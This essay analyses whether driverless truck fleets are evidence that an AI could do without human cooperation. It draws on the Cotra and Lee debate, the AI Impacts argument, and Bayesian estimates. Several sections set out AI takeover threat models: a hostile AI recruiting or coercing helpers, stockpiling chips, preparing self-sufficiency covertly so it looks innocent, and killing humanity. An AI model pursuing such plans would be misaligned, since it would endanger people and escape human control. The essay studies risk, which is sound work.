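In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about automated industrial processes. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to human operators. The operators then get the hardest tasks but less practice, because the machine does the routine work that kept them skilled.

Remote assistance fits this description quite well, since agents often get the questions that are hardest for the software, such as the one about the school bus in Austin.

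Bainbridge's argument explains why some work is left for people at any given time, but it doesn't show that the same work will always be left. At Motional, for example, stationary obstacles once caused most remote interactions and now cause only a small share. Her point about practice also makes human backup look less valuable. If the cars improve until an agent sees a certain kind of emergency only once a year, a second AI system trained on thousands of recordings might handle it better than the agent would.

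Missy Cummings and Philip Koopman focus more on what the public should demand from robotaxi companies. In a report carried by Cyprus Mail, Cummings says the whole point of remote operations is to have people available when the system doesn't respond as it should. Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that a company can handle an earthquake. Both would add permit requirements for fleets above a certain size.

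These are sensible demands for cars that share streets with ambulances. But an operator willing to block some streets and lose some vehicles could keep running a fleet that falls well short of the standard Cummings and Koopman want, so their standard doesn't establish whether a fleet could physically work without human backup.

Much of the need for human judgement also comes from other people. Of the 11 robotaxi and delivery robot incidents that Tandon and colleagues list, six involve police, firefighters or ambulance crews. The list isn't a random sample, since cities are more likely to report a blocked fire engine than a blocked van. A truck on an empty road wouldn't have to interpret a police officer's hand signals, but it would still have to deal with fallen trees, and it might need more help with those than with people.

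### What necessity can change

What a replacement costs in normal times is a poor guide to whether the replacement is possible. In early 1942 Japan captured the plantations that supplied most of America's natural rubber. Chemists already knew how to make a synthetic substitute, but American factories had made hardly any general-purpose synthetic rubber in 1941 because natural rubber was cheaper. By 1945 they were making more than 700,000 tons a year.

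The United States lacked a large synthetic rubber industry in 1941 because nobody had paid for one, and the war made the government pay. Building it took about three years, even though the country still had its chemists, builders and factory workers. An AI that lost human cooperation would lose the people who could build machines to do their work, just as it began to need those machines.

The timing matters less for software. An AI with access to the servers and the signing key could update its trucks, perhaps within days, to ignore dark signals and keep driving without a link. A replacement that needs new equipment, such as a charging robot, helps only if people install it before they leave or other machines can install it afterwards.

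### Where each support belongs

The table classifies the supports by what it would take to replace them, assuming the operator had time to prepare. Some classifications are borderline, and the last column gives the main reason to disagree.

| Support | Class | Reason | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data link | Choice | The driving computers are on board | Robotaxis need it for bookings |
| Permits and staffed phone lines | Choice | A change in the law would remove them | – |
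| Satellite positioning | Choice | Lidar and stored maps can replace it | – |
| Traffic signals | Choice | Trucks could coordinate by radio | Doesn't work if people still drive |
| Lane markings | Choice | A vehicle can use a good map instead | – |
| Map corrections | Choice | Software already does most of the work | Nobody has published how much people still check |
| Dispatch | Choice | A small computer at each depot could do it | – |
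| Grid electricity | Choice | Depots can use solar panels and batteries | May be too expensive in cloudy cities |
| Inspection before departure | Choice | Sensors find many defects, and an operator could accept more breakdowns | Unacceptable on busy roads |
| Remote advice | Unpaid-for | An AI could probably answer most requests, but staff are cheap | Koopman expects a lasting human role |
| Retraining | Unpaid-for | Software can do much of the labelling and testing | People still decide what the car should have done |
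| Charging and refuelling | Unpaid-for | Robots can do it but cost more than people | – |
| Diesel production | Unpaid-for | Electric trucks could replace diesel ones | Long routes would need many chargers |
| Tyre changes and coupling | Unpaid-for | Machines exist, with people tending them | Nobody has shown them working unattended for long |
| Loading pallets | Unpaid-for | Driverless forklifts and conveyor floors exist | – |
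| Loading mixed freight | Constraint | Robots still fail on awkward items | Standard bins could avoid much of it |
| Roadside recovery | Constraint | Nobody has shown a machine that can free any stuck truck | An operator could abandon some trucks |
| Repairing roads and bridges | Constraint | The damage is too varied for existing machines | A small network with detours needs less repair |
| Finding faults and varied repairs | Constraint | No company appears to sell a robot that can do it | Cotra thinks better AI could make existing robots much more useful |
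| Making chips, sensors and vehicles | Constraint | The supply chain needs people at many steps | Cotra expects AI to learn the missing skills |

Fifteen of the 20 supports remain by choice or because no one has paid to replace them, but replacing all 15 at once would be much harder than replacing any one. If each replacement had a 95% chance of working for a month without a person stepping in, and failures were independent, the chance of all 15 working for the month would be 0.95¹⁵, or about 46%. Some failures would be minor, and an operator could keep spares. But even if it had tested each machine separately, it would still have a lot to learn from running them together.

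Whether varied repairs are a deep constraint depends on why robots are bad at them. Cotra thinks the main obstacle is the robots' intelligence. If so, a better AI model could turn existing robots into useful mechanics, and the repairs would become work that could be automated but that nobody has yet paid to automate. Lee thinks the hardware is a serious obstacle too, because human hands have far more touch sensors than robot hands and can work for decades with very little maintenance.

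He allows that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, with bigger knobs, for example. A truck designed for easy repair, with large plugs, parts that slide out on rails and no wiring behind glued panels, would likewise need a much less capable robot to fix it. Vehicle designers could therefore remove part of this constraint before robot makers solved the rest, though the trucks would probably cost more.

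Chipmaking is harder to redesign. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the factories, because so much of the knowledge, such as which settings each machine needs, is in those workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a capable AI could recover the rest by reading and experimenting.

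Her first reply works only for knowledge that companies record, and they have less reason to record it for a dull step far up the supply chain than for TSMC's best machines. Her second reply could also cover the dull steps, but the experiments would use up chemicals, wafers and machine parts that the AI might not be able to replace.

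## What driverless fleets show about AI without human cooperation

An AI that had lost its human helpers would have to make chips, and it would also have to move them, along with fuel and spares. Driverless fleets look like evidence that it could do the moving. The case for doubting this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Driverless fleets need support systems that people run, such as loading, refuelling and repair.
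2. Those supports would lapse if people stopped cooperating.
3. A fleet's success with the supports in place doesn't predict its success without them.
4. Fleet growth is therefore weak evidence that an AI could move chips, fuel and spares alone.

All three premises are roughly true of the fleets running at the end of 2026. But there is a serious objection to each, and the replies to these objections limit what anyone can infer from the conclusion.

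### Needing people or just using them

A critic could argue that fleets don't need the people they use, since 15 of the 20 supports classified above depend on people by choice or because nobody has paid for a replacement.

But one missing replacement is enough to stop a fleet, and today's freight fleets still rely on people for loading.

The first premise therefore holds for the fleets companies have built so far. It could be false for a fleet that somebody had spent several years preparing to run without support staff, and an AI that expected to lose human cooperation would have a reason to prepare one. The preparations might not look suspicious, because an operator that wanted to save on wages would also buy charging robots.

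### Would people stop cooperating?

The second premise is only about what would happen if cooperation ended. It is hard to dispute, although some supports would last for years. The more interesting objection is that cooperation might not end.

People already work hard for AI systems without coercion. Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of* points out that people spend their days building server farms, chip factories and power supplies. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* describes how hostile AIs could recruit human allies through deception, blackmail or genuine promises of better treatment later. These allies could then rent property and servers in their own names. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks.

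But people's willingness to support driverless fleets today may be a poor guide to whether they would do so for an AI that had seized power. A technician who repairs a robotaxi charger works for a company that pays her and has to obey the law. If she knew she was working for such an AI, she might stay home, or she might still come in. In occupied France, railway workers kept trains running for the German army, though some also sabotaged them.

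If many people kept working, fleets would still have the support they have today, so their current record would be relevant again. The objection is a reason to think a complete loss of cooperation is less likely, but it doesn't show that a fleet could survive one.

### How few people would be enough

Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people. An AI couldn't easily coerce that many, though it might manage to coerce, bribe or persuade a few thousand.

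Cotra and Lee debate a scenario in which a thousand people without special training do physical work for an AI. They wear cameras on their heads, and the AI tells them what to do through earpieces. Cotra imagines millions of robots doing most of the work and people handling the rest. Lee agrees that an AI could direct people like this a decade or more before robots could replace them at a reasonable cost. But he thinks it would take far more than a thousand people, probably tens of millions, because the work is so scattered.

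Moving finished AI hardware would take very few driverless trucks. Suppose a data centre rack holds 72 AI chips and weighs 1.4 tonnes, and an AI needs 10 million new chips a year. Together, a year's racks would weigh about 194,000 tonnes. If each truck moves 2,000 tonnes a year, as in the spare-parts example, about 100 trucks could carry them all, half the number Aurora expected to have at the end of 2026.

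The trucks would carry about 27 loads of 20 tonnes a day. At the earlier estimate of 250 minutes of human work per load, this would take about 14 people working eight-hour shifts. Mechanics, fuel staff and technicians would add to this number, but the total might still be in the low hundreds.

The steel, concrete, chemicals and transformers needed to make those chips would weigh far more than the chips, and the people who make them would greatly outnumber the people who load the trucks. Road freight could therefore need only a few hundred helpers long before chipmaking did. The calculation also shows that an AI would be hardly any closer to doing without people if Aurora had 2,000 trucks instead of 200, because the number of trucks is not the main obstacle.

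### What success with help can predict

The best objection to the third premise is that driving is a real and difficult part of the job. Companies spent many years and billions of dollars automating it. If an AI tried to move freight without people, it would now have one fewer problem to solve.

That is true, but it leaves open how much freight would move if the people left. Planned Obsolescence, Cotra's newsletter, proposes measuring automation by how far output would fall without people. In farming, output would fall by 100%, as it would have a thousand years ago, because tractors don't plant crops by themselves. Removing the machines would also cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

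She defines three milestones using this measure. AI reaches adequacy in an industry when machines can produce something, however little, without people. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the industry more than removing the people. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. For example, a company trying to win as many chess games as possible per dollar would win more without people.

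Driverless trucking hasn't reached adequacy. Without people, deliveries would fall to zero once the trucks finished their current trips. They would also fall to zero without the driving software, since the trucks have no drivers. The same would be true of a fleet ten times the size, so growth alone can't show that a fleet is getting closer to adequacy.

Adequacy, like dependence, has to be judged over a stated period. A fleet with automatic loading might look adequate for two weeks and then run out of diesel, so a useful test has to last longer than the fleet's stocks do.

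### What fleet growth is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how much an observation should change somebody's mind:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false)

Take the claim that unaided logistics is near, meaning that within ten years an AI could keep chips, fuel and spares moving without people. Suppose fleets have a 90% chance of growing as they have if the claim is true, and an 80% chance if it is false. The second number is high because companies can make money from fleets that people support. (These numbers, like the others in this example, are invented.)

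The odds then rise by a factor of 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. Somebody who started at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, would end up at about 22%.

Applying this factor again every year would be a mistake. Once we know that people will pay for robotaxi rides and that the cars mostly work, another year of growth is unsurprising whether or not unaided logistics is near. Applying the factor for five years of growth would wrongly multiply the odds by 1.8 and raise the 20% to 31%.

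Fleet growth was more informative when people doubted that driverless cars would work at all. Suppose a sceptic once gave the technology a 50% chance of working. She thought unaided logistics had a 5% chance of being near if the technology worked and no chance if it didn't, so she gave it 2.5% overall. If growth was 90% likely with working technology and 10% likely without it, seeing the fleets grow would raise her estimate for the technology from 50% to 90% and her estimate for unaided logistics from 2.5% to 4.5%. Someone who was already confident that the cars would work would learn much less from the same growth.

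Driverless fleets failing to grow would be more informative than their growth. With the original numbers, the chance that they fail to grow is 10% if unaided logistics is near and 20% if it isn't. Failure would therefore halve the odds that unaided logistics is near, lowering a 20% probability to about 11%.

The fleets' dependence on human workers is also weak evidence that AI could never do without people. Companies would be using cheap human labour at the end of 2026 whether or not machines could replace it within ten years. An AI able to take over the world would presumably be much better at solving new problems than robotaxi software.

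### When could AI do without people?

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) sets a stricter test than moving freight. AI systems would have to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely after all humans had died, and prepare for rare disasters such as a solar storm that damages power grids.

The test depends on what people have let AI systems do, as well as on how capable the systems are. An AI might be capable of running a power plant and still lose its electricity because people had kept control of the plants. Cotra thinks that once AI systems can run their own supply chain, regulation, habit and physical bottlenecks will probably delay their widespread use within the AI industry by no more than a couple of years, because the companies involved will race to automate.

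She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. Lee disputed this on Twitter, and the magazine *Asterisk* then brought them together for the debate. He gives self-sufficiency less than a 10% chance of happening within 20 years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening. His median estimate is 50 years.

Lee and Cotra both use self-driving cars as a precedent. Lee says Waymo's software was handling 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, but that it was very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%. He also expects Waymo to need years to build enough cars and get permission to run them. Cotra thinks software quality was the main obstacle for self-driving cars, and that the same is true for humanoid robots.

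Part of Lee's precedent may not apply to a hostile AI, which wouldn't wait for a permit. But the AI would still need factories, and Lee expects the move from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots to take 10 to 20 years.

If factories made 10,000 humanoid robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 1.3 million in total after seven years and 164 million after 14. An AI that needed only a million robots could be ready about seven years sooner than one that needed 100 million.

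Durability matters even more, which is why Lee cares so much about repairs. If every robot broke after a week and nobody repaired it, only about 1.6 million would be working at any one time in the fourteenth year, despite the 82 million made that year.

Steady doubling of robot production is also an assumption. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) look instead at comparable products, factory construction times and the supply of components. These are better starting points because a shortage of one component can stop production from doubling.

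Cotra's forecast depends heavily on what happens in AI research. She expects that within the next couple of years AI systems will be able to make some research progress without people, and that they will reach parity about two years later. Supremacy might follow a year after that. She expects the resulting systems to learn physical skills, such as mining and electrical work, from far less data than today's systems need. If they don't, people would have to collect training data for thousands of unusual jobs, and her ten-year forecast would be hard to defend.

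She also thinks AI could become self-sufficient without a large robot workforce. Very capable systems might direct people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny self-copying machines, perhaps using biology. Lee doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it could take decades. He compares the problem to building a real bird. Aeroplanes are better than birds in some ways, but engineers can't build one that is as energy-efficient as a bird and can land on a branch. If the biological route worked, AI might hardly need highways or diesel, and driverless trucks would be even weaker evidence about when it could do without people.

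### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared losing a conflict with a very powerful AI to everybody on Earth falling dead in the same second. AI Impacts, a research group, replies that if this happened in a world like today's, the AI would probably lose too.

Power plants would break down with nobody to repair them. AI Impacts estimates that AI chips last about five to seven years. Making new ones takes skills that engineers learn from each other on the job. An AI might believe it could learn all this alone, but it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. An AI with long-term goals needs to survive to pursue them, so it would want to practise these skills first. People would find it easier to spot an AI running its own chip factory or power grid than one lying about its goals.

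An AI without human cooperation might rely on stockpiles while it learned. It wouldn't need a chip factory on the first day if it had good reason to expect one before its chips ran out. If it ran a tenth of the world's AI chips and kept the rest as spares, chips that last six years could in principle supply it for 60 years. The real figure would be lower because some electronic parts age even in storage.

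Electricity is the weak point of this plan. The public grid would soon fail, so the AI would need isolated solar power from the start, with robots able to maintain it and replace the chips. If it had such robots, it could take its time, but without them, stockpiles of chips and fuel would only delay its failure.

Another answer is that the AI would wait until it had enough robots. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* (TAI means transformative AI) says that an AI able to kill everybody at once would presumably have secured its independence already. On this view, AI Impacts' reasoning is right but much less reassuring, because the danger is only delayed. There might also be little warning. People would probably notice an AI secretly building a chip factory, but chip companies may openly automate their own factories for profit and let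 an AI run them.

Another commenter expects that the AI's cheapest and quickest route to self-sufficiency would involve keeping some humans alive, possibly for generations. AI Impacts replies that persuading or enslaving everyone with the relevant skills would be hard because those people are spread across the world.

In *The Silicon Leash*, the blogger dnhkng goes further and argues that force wouldn't work on these experts. He expects even a superintelligent AI to depend on human chipmakers for at least 10 to 20 years. Samsung and TSMC use the same lithography machines, but he says that in 2025 about 90% of TSMC's most advanced chips worked, compared with about half of Samsung's. He attributes the difference to unwritten know-how. The American engineers TSMC trained for its Arizona factory needed 12 to 18 months of practice in Taiwan, with colleagues who wanted to teach them.

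The comparison is good evidence that the machines and manuals aren't enough to match the best factory, but weaker evidence that an AI would be helpless without TSMC's staff. A factory where half the chips work needs 1.8 times as many wafers as one where 90% do to produce the same number of working chips. That is a serious problem for a company competing with TSMC, but an AI with no competitors could tolerate it. But Samsung reached 50% with thousands of experienced engineers of its own, and an AI without any might do much worse.

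New technology could shorten the supply chain. Electron-beam machines, for example, can draw a chip's pattern directly, without the complex lithography machines that only ASML makes. This method is far too slow for ordinary mass production, but an AI that didn't have to make a profit could run thousands of electron-beam machines side by side. It would still need pure silicon, chemicals and spare parts, and nobody has built a complete chip industry this way.

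Each of these answers requires preparation, good luck or human help, so AI Impacts has a strong argument against sudden extinction caused by an AI in a world like today's. One reader objects that the post never tries to solve the problems from the AI's side and so overlooks obvious partial solutions. The objection seems fair, since a plan that combined a few years of stockpiled chips, some solar-powered sites and several thousand captive technicians would be much harder to dismiss than any of these alone.

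The argument also assumes that the AI understands that it depends on people. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion imagines a successor to ChaosGPT, a 2023 experiment in which somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity. The successor seizes enough computers, communications and power to wreck society, but later needs maintenance and has nobody to do it. The AI would fail for the reasons AI Impacts gives, but too late to help the people it had harmed.

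### What would be better evidence

The most useful test would be a commercial version of the month-long trial suggested earlier for military vehicles. An operator could stock two depots and 20 trucks, then switch off remote assistance and send everybody home for 30 days. The freight should arrive in ordinary boxes and pallets, not as loose sand.

People would have to be ready to stop a truck that endangered somebody, and the operator would need permission to run the test on public roads. A private road network, like the one where Kodiak's trucks carry sand, would be an easier place to start. The operator should publish every intervention and stoppage, along with the daily deliveries. It should also cause some faults deliberately, since a burst tyre, a fallen box and a failed pump might not all happen in one month.

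The table compares this test with other observations, starting from a 20% chance that unaided logistics is near. All the numbers are invented, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

| Observation | Chance if near | Chance if not near | Odds multiply by | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleets keep growing | 90% | 80% | 1.125 | 22% |
| Total human work per mile, including loading and repair, falls by 90% | 70% | 35% | 2 | 33% |
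| Two depots deliver ordinary freight for 30 days with nobody helping | 50% | 5% | 10 | 71% |
| Robots keep trucks and each other repaired for six months with nobody helping | 40% | 2% | 20 | 83% |

If the two depots tried to run for 30 days and stopped early, the odds would fall by nearly half, and the 20% would become about 12%. Multiplying the factors from all the rows together would be a mistake, because a company that had reached the result in the last row would probably have reached the others on the way.

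The 30-day test would still leave out most of the supply chain, since the depots would start with fuel and parts that people had made. The map of human work that Cotra wants would cover the rest, and repeating it every year would show how quickly the human share was shrinking. She would also track how good robot hands are and how many humanoid robots factories make.

Lee would watch how many humanoid robots there are, what they can do, what they cost and how easily they can be repaired. Cotra would count specialised machines as progress if they took over more of the chain, but Lee disagrees and expects companies to keep pairing them with people. A driverless truck is one such machine. If driverless trucks filled the roads while people still loaded nearly all of them and factories made hardly any humanoid robots, Lee would take it as a sign that AI still needed people.
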